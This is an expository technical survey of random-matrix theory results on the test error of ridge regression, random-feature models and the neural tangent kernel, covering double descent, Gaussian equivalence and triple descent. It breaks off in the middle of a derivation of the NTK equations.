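# Random-matrix theory of generalisation in linear and random-feature neural networks

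## The models, the limit and the curve to be explained

Random-matrix theory is the study of the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have used it to study how large an error a model fitted to a limited set of examples will make on new ones. Nobody can calculate this error in advance for most neural networks, but an exact formula exists for a few simple kinds when the number of examples, the dimension of the inputs and the width of the network are all large. Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington, then at Google Brain, published two such calculations in 2020 for networks with one hidden layer. These networks are much simpler than the ones people use in practice, but both show the same odd behaviour, in that making a model bigger can improve its predictions even after it has fitted its training data perfectly.

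### Fitting a model and testing it

A training set holds m examples. Each consists of an input x, a list of n0 numbers, and a label y, which equals some unknown target function of x plus random noise of variance s. The training error of a model is the average squared gap between its predictions and the labels over those m examples. Its test error is the expected squared gap on a fresh example from the same distribution. (Many of the formulas compare the prediction with the noise-free target, which only lowers the test error by the constant s.)

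Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum w·x. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

sum over the training set of (y − w·x)² + gamma |w|²

where the ridge constant gamma sets the penalty on large weights. Authors who average the loss over samples work with gamma/m instead. At gamma = 0, with more independent examples than weights, this is ordinary least squares. With more weights than examples, infinitely many choices of w fit the training data exactly, and ridge regression with gamma shrinking to zero picks the one of smallest length. This is the minimum-norm fit, also known as the "ridgeless" fit. Gradient descent started from zero finds the same one, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain. Every step adds a combination of training inputs to w, so w never leaves the space those inputs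 span, and only one exact fit lies there.

The ridge prediction depends on the inputs only through their inner products. Put the inner products of all pairs of training inputs into an m × m matrix K, those between the training inputs and a new input x into a column K_x, and the labels into a row Y. Then the prediction is

ŷ(x) = Y (K + gamma I)⁻¹ K_x

so gamma is the amount added to the diagonal before inversion. Kernel regression keeps this formula and swaps the inner product for another measure of similarity, the kernel, which is itself an inner product of some list of features of the two inputs. The fit remains a linear problem while the predictions can bend with x.

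### Random features and the neural tangent kernel

The random feature model is a network with one hidden layer of n1 units. Its first-layer weights form an n1 × n0 matrix W1 of independent standard Gaussian entries and stay fixed during training. The hidden layer turns an input x into n1 features, σ(W1 x/√n0), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. Ridge regression then fits the n1 output weights to these features. The kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their feature vectors divided by n1.

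In an ordinary network, training changes the first-layer weights too. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that governs this case. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′, taken with respect to all the weights. It measures how far a small training step on x′ moves the output at x. For a network with one hidden layer, the NTK is the sum of one part from each layer, and the second-layer part is exactly the random feature kernel. Such a network has n1(n0 + 1) weights in total.

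A wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like regression with this kernel because training barely changes K. Under squared error and very small steps, the network's outputs on the training set change at a rate proportional to K times the remaining errors. In general K changes with the weights, which makes the equation intractable. But a wide network's output is a sum over many hidden units, so a tiny change in each weight is enough to fit the labels. The gradients, and therefore K, stay nearly constant, and the equation becomes linear. The errors then decay exponentially, fastest along the eigenvectors of K with the largest eigenvalues. Training converges to the kernel formula above with gamma set to zero, plus an offset from the network's initial outputs, which one can remove by subtracting those outputs throughout training.

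Jacot and colleagues proved that as the widths go to infinity, the NTK converges to a non-random kernel and stays fixed during training. Each finite-width network has its own kernel, called the empirical NTK. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that for small enough learning rates, a network of width n stays within order 1/√n of its linear approximation. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps, and found that the change in the empirical kernel shrank faster with width, nearly as 1/n.

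The argument requires the width to be much larger than the number of examples, and it can fail when the two are comparable. Adlam and Pennington (2020) acknowledge this in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*; they define their model by the kernel formula and test gradient descent separately. Where the argument holds, the network also keeps its initial features, whereas practical networks usually learn theirs.

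### The U-shaped curve and double descent

Statisticians traditionally split test error into bias and variance. If the same model is fitted to many training sets, the bias is the squared gap between the average prediction and the target, and the variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average. (A network with random weights has more than one source of scatter, and Adlam and Pennington (2020) separated them in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*.) A model with too few parameters cannot express the target and has high bias, while one with too many fits the noise and has high variance. The sum should therefore trace a U when plotted against model size, with the best model at an intermediate size. One textbook concluded that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

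Large neural networks routinely reach zero training error and still predict well. To account for this, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the classical U-shaped curve of test error against model size and named the result double descent. Test error falls, climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which the training data can first be fitted exactly, then falls again. In their cleanest case, they trained a random feature model, with sines and cosines as the features, on 10,000 images of digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, it beat the best model from the bottom of the U, and the limiting kernel with infinitely many features beat every finite model.

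Their explanation is based on the length, or norm, of the weight vector. At the threshold, there is essentially one exact fit, however irregular. Beyond it there are many, so the minimum-norm fit can be smoother. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, a fit with 40 random features had a rescaled weight norm of about 695, while one with 4,000 features had a norm of about 159 and looked much smoother.

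Physicists had plotted the double descent curve for a simple linear classifier in the 1990s, before it had that name, according to *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*. Curth (2024) suggests in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that statisticians missed it partly because they often measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise on the labels. A second descent can appear only in the error on new inputs. At the training inputs, a model that fits the data exactly reproduces the old noise while the new label carries new noise, so the expected squared gap between prediction and label is 2s, where s is the noise variance, whatever the model's size.

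### The proportional limit and the spread of eigenvalues

Suppose the n0 coordinates of each input are independent with mean zero and variance one (the isotropic case). Let X be the n0 × m matrix whose columns are the training inputs. The sample covariance S = XXᵀ/m estimates the true covariance, which is the identity matrix. If n0 stays fixed while m grows, as in classical statistics, S converges to the identity and all its eigenvalues converge to 1.

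If n0 grows in proportion to m, with phi = n0/m fixed, each entry of S still converges. But S has about n0² entries, each with an error of order 1/√m, and together these errors keep the eigenvalues spread out however large m becomes. The histogram of the eigenvalues converges to the Marchenko-Pastur law. For phi below 1, this law runs from (1 − √phi)² to (1 + √phi)², with mean 1 and variance phi.

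The proportional limit extends this to networks by taking m, n0 and n1 to infinity together, with phi = n0/m and psi = n0/n1 held fixed. The ratio phi/psi = n1/m measures overparameterisation. In this limit, the test error from a single random training set concentrates on a non-random value, which makes an exact formula possible. However, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) point out in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* that a model of this kind can learn only linear functions of the inputs when the number of samples is only proportional to the dimension. A nonlinear target produces the same limiting error as a linear one with suitable noise.

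Ridge regression uses S through the inverse (S + cI)⁻¹, with c = gamma/m. A matrix of this form is a resolvent. Its normalised trace,

g(c) = (1/n0) tr (S + cI)⁻¹ = the average of 1/(λ + c) over the eigenvalues λ of S,

is the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalue distribution, evaluated at −c. Someone who knows g as a function of a complex argument can recover the whole distribution from it, and g is usually far easier to find than the distribution. For the Marchenko-Pastur law it solves a quadratic equation:

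phi c g² + (1 − phi + c) g = 1

At c = 0 this gives g = 1/(1 − phi), which diverges as phi approaches 1. Such a non-random expression that approximates a function of a large random matrix is called a deterministic equivalent. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) explains that when the matrix entries are independent and have light enough tails, the deterministic equivalent depends only on their means and variances, so the data need not be Gaussian.

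### Least squares near the threshold

The peak already appears in ordinary least squares, where one can trace it to its cause in a few lines. Let the target be linear, b·x, with isotropic Gaussian inputs and more examples than dimensions. The fitted weights miss b by (XXᵀ)⁻¹X times the vector of label noise. On a fresh input the expected squared error is the squared length of that miss, and averaging over the noise gives

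s tr (XXᵀ)⁻¹ = (s/m) × the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues of S

There is no bias; all of the error is noise that the fit has absorbed. For Gaussian inputs the average of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the identity divided by m − n0 − 1, as long as m exceeds n0 + 1. So the expected error is exactly s n0/(m − n0 − 1), and in the proportional limit it tends to s phi/(1 − phi). With m = 200:

| n0 | phi | exact error | limiting error | range of eigenvalues (Marchenko-Pastur) |
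|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.11 s | 0.11 s | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.01 s | 1.00 s | 0.086 to 2.91 |
| 180 | 0.90 | 9.47 s | 9.00 s | 0.0026 to 3.80 |
| 190 | 0.95 | 21.1 s | 19.0 s | 0.0006 to 3.90 |

Between n0 = 100 and n0 = 180 the largest eigenvalue hardly changes, while the smallest falls by a factor of more than thirty. The error depends on the reciprocals of the eigenvalues, so the smallest ones mostly determine it. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law at phi = 0.9, about a sixth of the eigenvalues lie below 0.1, and they contribute roughly five sixths of the sum of reciprocals. A small eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the training inputs vary very little. Fitting a slope to such a narrow spread of inputs gives an estimate dominated by label noise. New inputs vary by the normal amount in that direction, so the error in the slope produces a large error in the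 prediction.

A ridge penalty reduces the noise from these directions because it replaces each 1/λ in the sum with λ/(λ + c)², which stays small when λ is small. At phi = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the noise contribution calculated from g and its derivative is about 1.08 s, compared with 9 s for the unpenalised fit, but shrinking the weights adds a bias of about 0.12 |b|².

Past the threshold, where n0 exceeds m, S has n0 − m eigenvalues equal to zero. The minimum-norm fit leaves those directions alone, and the remaining eigenvalues move away from zero again as n0 grows. Hastie and colleagues give the limiting error there:

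|b|² (1 − 1/phi) + s/(phi − 1)

The first term is the bias, which rises because the m training inputs span a shrinking fraction of the n0-dimensional space. The second term is the absorbed noise, and its fall produces the second descent. In this model the error is always lowest below the threshold, so linear regression with isotropic inputs reproduces the peak but not the benefit of larger models that practitioners see.

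### Separating the model from the data

The horizontal axis of that comparison is also flawed, because in linear regression n0 is both the number of parameters and the dimension of the data, so each point on the curve belongs to a different learning problem. Adlam and Pennington see no natural way to change the capacity of a linear model without also changing the data distribution. Hastie and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also studying a target that depends on more coordinates than the model may use. If the signal is strong enough, the lowest error in that set-up can fall beyond the threshold. But each added parameter also gives the model a new part of the input, so we still can't tell how much of the gain comes from size alone.

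The random feature model removes the ambiguity. All n1 features are functions of the same n0 input coordinates, so one can widen the hidden layer without changing the inputs, the target or the training set. In the proportional limit, this varies psi and keeps phi constant. Without a ridge penalty, the peak is at n1 = m. The model is harder to analyse because the entries of σ(W1X/√n0) depend on one another through the nonlinearity, so the Marchenko-Pastur law for independent entries does not apply directly. Gaussian equivalence solves this by replacing the nonlinear features with a linear map of the input plus independent Gaussian noise, which leaves the limiting error unchanged.

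## 2017–2019: replacing nonlinear features with linear ones plus noise

Let F = σ(W1X/√n0) be the n1 × m matrix of features that the hidden layer computes from the training inputs. Without σ, F would be a product of two Gaussian matrices, whose eigenvalues were already known. A layer with n0 = 100 and m = n1 = 1,000 computes a million features from 200,000 random numbers, so the features are dependent, and σ makes that dependence nonlinear. Before 2017, few results covered such matrices.

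### Two numbers that describe the activation

Pennington and Worah (2017), in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, calculated the eigenvalue distribution of FFᵀ/m for Gaussian weights and inputs, with σ shifted so that its average over a standard Gaussian z is zero. They used the method of moments. The average k-th power of the eigenvalues equals the trace of (FFᵀ/m)^k divided by n1, and the trace expands into a large sum of products of entries of F. Each product corresponds to a graph. Pennington and Worah worked out which graphs still contribute in the proportional limit and added them up. The answer is a quartic equation for the normalised trace of the resolvent, and the activation function enters it only through two constants:

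eta = E σ(z)²  and  zeta = (E σ′(z))²

Eta is the variance of a feature. Zeta is the part of that variance that comes from the linear component of σ, because for Gaussian z the average slope E σ′(z) equals E zσ(z), the slope of the best linear fit. So zeta never exceeds eta, and the two are equal only when σ is linear. When zeta = 0, the quartic reduces to the Marchenko-Pastur equation, as though the entries of F were independent.

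To check that nothing else about σ matters, Pennington and Worah calculated how well the model memorises random labels on random inputs. Each simulation used a new random fifth-degree polynomial as the activation, with only the ratio eta/zeta fixed, and the training errors matched the predicted curves. At a given ridge, activations with small zeta memorised best, and Pennington and Worah suggested trying such functions in practice. This advice does not apply to test error in this limit.

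### Deriving the equivalence

Take a fresh input x and two hidden units with weight vectors w and w′. The numbers that enter σ, z = w·x/√n0 and z′ = w′·x/√n0, are close to standard Gaussians with correlation rho = w·w′/n0. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so rho is typically of order 1/√n0. Now expand σ in Hermite polynomials, a family that starts with z and (z² − 1)/√2 and whose members are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian:

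σ(z) = c1 z + c2 (z² − 1)/√2 + c3 h3(z) + …

Here c1² = zeta, and the squares of all the coefficients add up to eta. Hermite polynomials of different degree stay uncorrelated even between z and z′, which gives the covariance of the two features as

E σ(z)σ(z′) = zeta rho + c2² rho² + c3² rho³ + …

For a unit paired with itself, rho = 1 and the sum is eta. For two different units, the first term dominates. With n0 = 10,000, a typical rho is 0.01, so for the ReLU activation max(z, 0) the first term is 0.0025 and the second is about 0.000008.

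There are about n1² such pairs, though, so small covariances can add up. The first terms together form the matrix zeta W1W1ᵀ/n0, whose eigenvalues stay of order one. The squared terms form a matrix whose eigenvalues shrink to zero, except possibly for one, and a single direction has no effect on the limiting error. What survives is

covariance of the features ≈ (zeta/n0) W1W1ᵀ + (eta − zeta) I

A linear map of the input plus independent noise has exactly this covariance. Gaussian equivalence therefore replaces F with

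√(zeta/n0) W1X + √(eta − zeta) Theta

where Theta is an n1 × m matrix of independent standard Gaussians.

The ReLU has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.399, which one subtracts to centre it. Its average slope is 1/2, so zeta = 0.25. The mean of max(z, 0)² is also 1/2, so eta = 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The noise term accounts for the remaining 0.091 or so, which is 27% of the variance. For a centred absolute value, zeta = 0 and the noise term accounts for all of the variance.

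In the real network, the same input always produces the same features, so they contain no noise of this kind. But the nonlinear part of σ varies across units and inputs in a way that affects a linear fit to the features just as noise would.

Sandrine Péché reached the same linear-plus-noise description in 2019 by studying eigenvalues. According to *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024), she found a simple matrix with the same limiting eigenvalue distribution as Pennington and Worah's. It is the sum of a linear part and a matrix of independent entries, and the phenomenon has since been nicknamed "linear plus chaos". In *A Random Matrix Perspective on Mixtures of Nonlinearities in High Dimensions* (2022, first a 2019 preprint), Adlam, Levinson and Pennington added random biases to the hidden units, so that different units in effect apply different activation functions.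 They derived exact training and test errors for a linear target and found that a mixture of activations can beat the best single activation on both.

### Why only the linear part of a target is learnable

After the replacement, the features depend on the input only through W1x, and the noise carries no information about the target. The target is the sum of a linear part b·x and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, and the model cannot predict the remainder.

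Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A quadratic target can have a separate coefficient for each of the n0(n0 + 1)/2 products of pairs of input coordinates, which is 5,050 coefficients when n0 = 100. A few hundred examples cannot determine them all without extra information about which ones matter. Learning quadratic targets in general takes a number of samples that grows like n0². Researchers worked out this regime later.

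Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, a paper first circulated in 2019, made this precise. They drew both the inputs and the weight vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius √n0, and proved that in the proportional limit, for any fixed positive ridge, the error against the noise-free target is

|b|² B + (s + q) V + q

where s is the variance of the label noise and q the variance of the target's nonlinear remainder. B and V depend only on phi, psi, the ridge and the activation's two constants. The remainder enters twice. The model misses it on new inputs, which costs q, and on the training inputs it disturbs the labels just as extra noise of variance q would.

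The theorem requires the remainder to be random and have no preferred direction, such as a quadratic form with random coefficients. Mei and Montanari also simulated fixed functions, using n0 = 100 and m = 300 to compare three targets: x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 without noise, and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise. All three have s + q = 0.5, and their test errors were nearly equal at every width.

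### The exact test error

The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix determine how well the model memorises random labels, but test error also depends on the eigenvectors, since it matters whether the target lies along directions that the model fits well. Mei and Montanari reduced the error to three traces that combine the resolvent with the matrices of weights, inputs and features. They then built a larger matrix, of size n1 + m, with five adjustable parameters, so that derivatives of its log-determinant with respect to those parameters give the three traces. To find the log-determinant, they calculated how removing one row and column at a time changes the resolvent, which led to two coupled equations in two unknowns. B and V are ratios of polynomials in the product of these unknowns.

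The full polynomials are long. Below the interpolation threshold, with no ridge, Gaussian equivalence gives the answer in a few lines. Suppose the target is linear. Even with unlimited data, n1 noisy features cannot reproduce b·x exactly. Let D be the fraction of its variance that the best combination of features misses. Since everything is Gaussian, the missed part is independent of the features and behaves like label noise of variance D|b|². Least squares with n1 Gaussian features and m examples turns noise of variance v into an error of v n1/(m − n1), just as it did for linear regression. Adding the missed part itself gives

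error = (D |b|² + s n1/m) / (1 − n1/m)

The Marchenko-Pastur law for the weight matrix determines D, which is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(1 − D)(1 + (eta − zeta)/(zeta D)) = n1/n0

If σ is linear and n1 < n0, this gives D = 1 − n1/n0, which is the fraction of input directions that the hidden layer does not capture. If ζ is close to zero, D is close to 1. A network with a centred absolute value as its activation can fit its training labels perfectly and still predict no better than a constant.

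The formula also explains why the error of random-feature regression peaks at the threshold even when the labels are noise-free. The error from the part of the target that the features do not capture diverges there, whereas in linear regression only the error from label noise does. Mei and Montanari describe this as a divergence of the bias. They average over the label noise alone, so their bias includes the variation from the random weights and inputs.

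For the ReLU with m = 3n0, |b| = 1 and no ridge, their formulas give these values:

| n1/m | bias | contribution of label noise | error at s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.11 s | 0.90 |
| 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.56 s | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 9.0 s | 3.43 |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 10.3 s | 3.54 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 s | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 s | 0.13 |
| infinite | 0.028 | 0.32 s | 0.092 |

Below the peak, the best network has about 0.36 hidden units per example and an error of 0.77. A network with twice as many units as examples does better, and the error keeps falling as width increases. In this example, the bias above the threshold is 0.028 + 0.145/(n1/m − 1) to the digits given, and the noise contribution is 0.322 s + s/(n1/m − 1). Both therefore approach their final values fairly slowly as width increases.

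Advani and Saxe in 2017, and then Hastie and colleagues, had used random-matrix theory to find the peak in linear models. Hastie and colleagues had also calculated the label-noise part of the random-feature error without a ridge. Mei and Montanari were the first to obtain the whole curve, with its minimum at infinite width, without assuming any special structure in the target. The formula agreed closely with simulations that used the ReLU, noise-free labels and m = 3n0, averaged over 20 runs.

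The theorem holds for a fixed ridge as the sizes go to infinity, and the ridge goes to zero only afterwards. Mei and Montanari conjectured, but did not prove, that the minimum-norm fit, with the ridge exactly zero, has the same limiting error.

### Ridge, noise and the ridge that comes for free

A positive ridge lowers the peak. With the best ridge for each width, the peak disappears and the error falls steadily as the network widens. In Mei and Montanari's calculation, the rescaled squared norm of the output weights rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it, as Belkin and colleagues' explanation of double descent would suggest.

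For very wide networks the best ridge is sometimes zero. Gaussian equivalence explains why. As n1 grows far beyond m and n0, the kernel matrix on the training inputs approaches

zeta XᵀX/n0 + (eta − zeta) I

The noise in the features averages out between different inputs and remains only on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, where the ridge constant gamma is also added. An infinitely wide random feature model is therefore linear ridge regression with a total ridge of gamma + eta − zeta. With the ReLU, the model has a ridge of 0.091 even when gamma is zero. Mei and Montanari call this "self-induced" regularisation.

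Whether it is too much depends on the noise. With isotropic inputs, the total ridge that minimises the error of this linear problem is zeta (s + q)/|b|². So adding any gamma at all hurts when the signal-to-noise ratio |b|²/(s + q) is above

zeta/(eta − zeta)

which is about 2.75 for the ReLU. (Mei and Montanari's expression for this critical ratio looks as if it depends on the number of samples, but it simplifies to the one above.) At a ratio of 5, the ideal total is 0.05 and the activation already supplies 0.091. At a ratio of 1/5, the ideal total is 1.25, so the model needs a gamma of about 1.16.

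The infinitely wide network in the last row of the table has an error of 0.092, whereas ordinary least squares on the raw inputs would have an error of 0.100 and linear ridge regression with the best ridge 0.087. So on isotropic data in this limit, the random feature model reproduces the double descent curve of large networks but has no advantage over a well-tuned linear model.

### Fixed data instead of Gaussian data

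Photographs and handwritten digits are not isotropic. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, avoided the issue by treating the training inputs as given and only the weights as random. Let Φ be the m × m kernel matrix averaged over the weights, which is the kernel of an infinitely wide network. They proved that the average resolvent of the finite network's kernel matrix K approaches a deterministic equivalent:

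(K + gamma I)⁻¹ ≈ (Φ/(1 + δ) + gamma I)⁻¹

where δ is the positive number that satisfies

δ = (1/n1) tr [Φ (Φ/(1 + δ) + gamma I)⁻¹]

Multiplying through by 1 + δ shows that a finite-width network predicts, on average, like the infinitely wide one with the ridge raised from gamma to gamma(1 + δ), where δ vanishes as the width n1 grows. Variation in the predictions between draws of the weights adds a separate term to the error.

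Louart and colleagues used this result to prove a formula for the training error. They derived a formula for the test error only heuristically, so they stated it as a conjecture. They tested both formulas on images of sevens and nines, with 512 hidden units, 784 pixels and 1,024 training images. The simulated errors, averaged over 100 draws of the weights, matched the formulas well for three smooth or piecewise linear activations, and nearly as well for activations with jumps. Evaluating the formulas was 100 to 500 times faster than running the simulations. The formulas are general, but one must compute Φ for each data set, so they do not give a single curve in phi and psi.

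Their work also contains an exception to the rule that only linear targets are learnable. They considered two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean but different covariances, which no linear function can separate. One quadratic function separates them well, and because the data are not isotropic, it stands out from the thousands of others as an isolated eigenvalue of Φ. With a quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, the network's test error was slightly below that of always predicting zero. With weights of ±1, which have the same mean and variance, the network failed, as the formulas predicted, because the relevant term in Φ depends on the fourth moment of the weights and cancels for ±1. The simple form of Gaussian equivalence, which uses only two constants, therefore relies on the inputs having no such structure.

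*A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features* (Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, 2020) extended the approach to features that come in pairs, the cosine and the sine of the same random projection. Practitioners use these features to approximate the Gaussian kernel with less computation, because every entry of K converges to the corresponding kernel value as the number of features grows. When the number of features is only proportional to m, the small errors in the m² entries accumulate, as they do in a sample covariance matrix, and K as a whole stays far from the Gaussian kernel matrix. On images of threes and sevens, the Gaussian kernel predicted the training error badly for networks with few features. The corrected formula, which has one δ for the cosines and another for the sines, fitted almost perfectly.

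Liao and colleagues also proved a formula for the test error, under fairly mild conditions on how the data concentrate. With almost no ridge, the test error peaks where the number of features, counting both cosines and sines, equals m. The peak depends on the test inputs being new. When they tested the model at this threshold on training images with a little added noise, the test error stayed as low as the training error until the noise variance exceeded roughly the ridge (averaged over samples), and then grew in proportion to the variance.

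### Proofs of the equivalence and the replica method

Two sets of features with the same covariance can give different test errors. Mei and Montanari showed that the errors match for ridge regression by also computing the Gaussian model's error and getting the same formula. In 2020 Hong Hu and Yue Lu proved a more general result that covers other convex losses, including some used for classification. Their proof replaces the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones one example at a time and bounds the total change in training and test error. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a strongly convex penalty on the weights and a smooth, odd activation function, which excludes the ReLU, although simulations with it agree with the theory.

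Physicists often obtain such formulas by the replica method instead. They treat the output weights as a physical system in which settings with low training loss are more probable. They then need the average of log Z, where Z is a sum over all possible settings. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but log Z is the limit of (Z^r − 1)/r as r goes to zero. So they average Z^r for whole numbers r, which amounts to studying r copies of the system that share the same data, and then extend the result to r = 0. This last step has no general justification, but the method handles many losses for which no random-matrix calculation exists. For squared error, Z is a Gaussian integral, and its logarithm contains the logarithm of a determinant, the kind of quantity that Mei and Montanari computed with a full proof.

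More recent accounts treat all these replacements as one idea. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* defines a "high-dimensional equivalent" as any simpler matrix that gives the same limiting value of a chosen number, such as the test error, even if its entries differ greatly from those of the original. A deterministic equivalent is the special case for linear models, and Gaussian equivalence is one of the "linear equivalents" for nonlinear models. The method centres on the resolvent more than the eigenvalue distribution, because the resolvent retains information about the eigenvectors that its trace discards.

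In 2022 Andrea Montanari and Basil Saeed weakened the conditions further. They proved, without requiring the loss to be convex, that the limiting training error depends on the features only through their covariance. They also proved a similar but weaker result for the test error. The first-layer weights still have to be random, and the equivalence can fail once training has changed them. They verified their conditions for random features and for some neural tangent models, in which the gradients with respect to the first-layer weights are additional features.

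## 2020: the neural tangent kernel and a third descent

Training both layers of a network, instead of only the output weights, raises the number of trainable parameters from n1 to p = n1(n0 + 1), which grows like m² when the ratios between m, n0 and n1 stay fixed. Adlam and Pennington calculated the test error of this larger model in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* and found that the error can peak twice, once where p is about m and again where p is of order m². The paper's subtitle calls this "triple descent" because a curve with two peaks has three descents.

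The inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors, and a wide random network supplies the labels. By Gaussian equivalence, this target acts like a linear function b·x plus noise. The network that learns it computes

N(x) = W2 σ(W1 x/√n0)/√n1

where σ has mean zero and the n1 output weights in W2 start as independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance a. The model's predictions come from the kernel formula, with this network's empirical NTK as the kernel.

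### Two kernels of different rank

Write z and z′ for the numbers that enter a hidden unit at the inputs x and x′, and w for that unit's output weight. The two parts of the NTK, one from each layer, are then

K1(x, x′) = (x·x′/n0) × the average of w² σ′(z) σ′(z′) over the hidden units

K2(x, x′) = the average of σ(z) σ(z′) over the hidden units

K1 is an inner product of n0 n1 features, one for each first-layer weight. K2 is the random feature kernel, with n1 features. The rank of a matrix of inner products cannot exceed the number of features. So as the network widens, K1 can reach its full rank m only when n0 n1 passes m, which is also where p passes m. From about that point, the model can fit any labels exactly. K2 can reach full rank only once n1 reaches m, where p = m(n0 + 1), or roughly phi m².

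Adlam and Pennington call the range below p = m "classical", the range between m and m² "abundant" and the range beyond m² "superabundant". The model can fit all the training data well before the upper boundary, but its error can still peak there because the full model contains K2. On its own, K2 would give the diverging error of the random feature model at n1 = m. How much of that peak remains in the full model depends on what K1 adds.

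### The first-layer kernel turns linear

K1 is the entrywise product of two random matrices. In the proportional limit, this multiplication makes most of the randomness negligible, so K1 is easier to analyse than it looks, even though random-matrix theory had few results on such products.

Suppose m, n0 and n1 are all 10,000. For two different inputs, x·x′/n0 is typically about 0.01. The average of w² σ′(z) σ′(z′) is close to a zeta, with random fluctuations that are also around 0.01. The product is therefore a zeta x·x′/n0 plus a fluctuation of about 0.0001, or 1/m. An m × m matrix of independent entries of that size has a largest eigenvalue of about 2/√m, here 0.02, which vanishes as m grows. On the diagonal, x·x/n0 is close to 1 and the average is close to a eta′, where eta′ = E σ′(z)². Putting the two cases together gives

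K1 ≈ a (eta′ − zeta) I + a zeta XᵀX/n0

Adlam and Pennington proved that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero, apart from a matrix whose entries are all equal. That matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so it does not affect the limiting error.

K1 thus has n0 n1 features but behaves like the kernel of linear regression on the raw inputs, with a built-in ridge penalty. For the ReLU, eta′ = 1/2 and zeta = 1/4, so K1 is a/4 times (I + XᵀX/n0). Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, independently reached a similar description for networks with several hidden layers. In their limit, the NTK has the same eigenvalue distribution as a weighted sum of the layers' feature kernels. Their predictions agreed with the observed eigenvalues on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

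### Linear pencils and block traces

Gaussian equivalence simplifies K2, so K can be written in terms of three Gaussian matrices: X, W1 and the noise matrix Theta. But the test error contains the inverse of K + gamma I, and the same matrices appear both inside and outside that inverse, so standard arguments, which require these factors to be independent, do not apply.

Adlam and Pennington dealt with this by using a linear pencil, a larger block matrix whose blocks are each linear in the random matrices and whose inverse contains the desired expression as one block. The simplest example is for linear ridge regression, where one wants the inverse of cI + XᵀX/n0. Take

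```
L = [ cI    Xᵀ/n0 ]
    [ −X    I     ]
```

The top left block of L⁻¹ is (cI + XᵀX/n0)⁻¹, although L contains no product of X with itself. For example, if the blocks are single numbers with c = 1, X = 2 and n0 = 1, the rows of L are (1, 2) and (−2, 1), and the top left entry of L⁻¹ is 1/5 = 1/(1 + 2²).

Free probability is a set of rules for finding the eigenvalues of sums and products of large random matrices that have no relation to one another. Its operator-valued version handles block matrices like L. It replaces the single normalised trace of a resolvent with a small matrix G, which holds the normalised trace of each block of the inverse, as *Deep equilibrium networks are sensitive to initialization statistics* (2022) explains in an appendix. If the random blocks are Gaussian, G solves

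Z G = I + C(G) G

where Z contains the constant parts of the blocks, and C(G) adds up the entries of G, each weighted by the covariance between two blocks and by a block size. A problem about matrices with thousands of rows becomes a handful of equations for ordinary numbers.

For the small example, let g1 and g2 be the normalised traces of the top left and bottom right blocks of L⁻¹. The equation becomes

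1/g1 = c + g2

1/g2 = 1 + g1 m/n0

When m = n0, eliminating g2 leaves c g1² + c g1 = 1, the Marchenko-Pastur equation at phi = 1.

For the NTK, the pencil for the inverse kernel is a 4×4 block matrix. The test error contains products of two inverses and splits into five terms, each needing its own larger pencil. Adlam and Pennington solved the resulting polynomial systems by algebra. They did not check every condition needed to make the method rigorous, arguing instead that the entries of K are only weakly correlated.

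Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, later gave a rigorous theory for pencils with correlated blocks. They showed that the equation for the deterministic equivalent has exactly one admissible solution. There is no simple general test for whether this solution is stable under small changes, so one must prove stability separately for each new pencil. They proved it for random feature regression on given training and test data, for which Louart and colleagues had only conjectured their test-error formula.

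### Two equations and a rescaled training error

The calculation comes down to two normalised traces:

tau1 = (1/m) tr (K + gamma I)⁻¹

tau2 = (1/m) tr [(XᵀX/n0) (K + gamma I)⁻¹]

The first is the average reciprocal eigenvalue of the kernel matrix with the ridge added. The second gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary a lot, which is where a linear target lies. They satisfy two coupled equations:

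1/tau1 = gamma + a(eta′ − zeta) + (eta − zeta) h + zeta (a + h) tau2/tau1

tau1/tau2 = 1 + zeta (a + h) tau1/phi

Here h is shorthand for

h = 1 / (1 + (psi/phi) [(eta − zeta) tau1 + zeta tau2])

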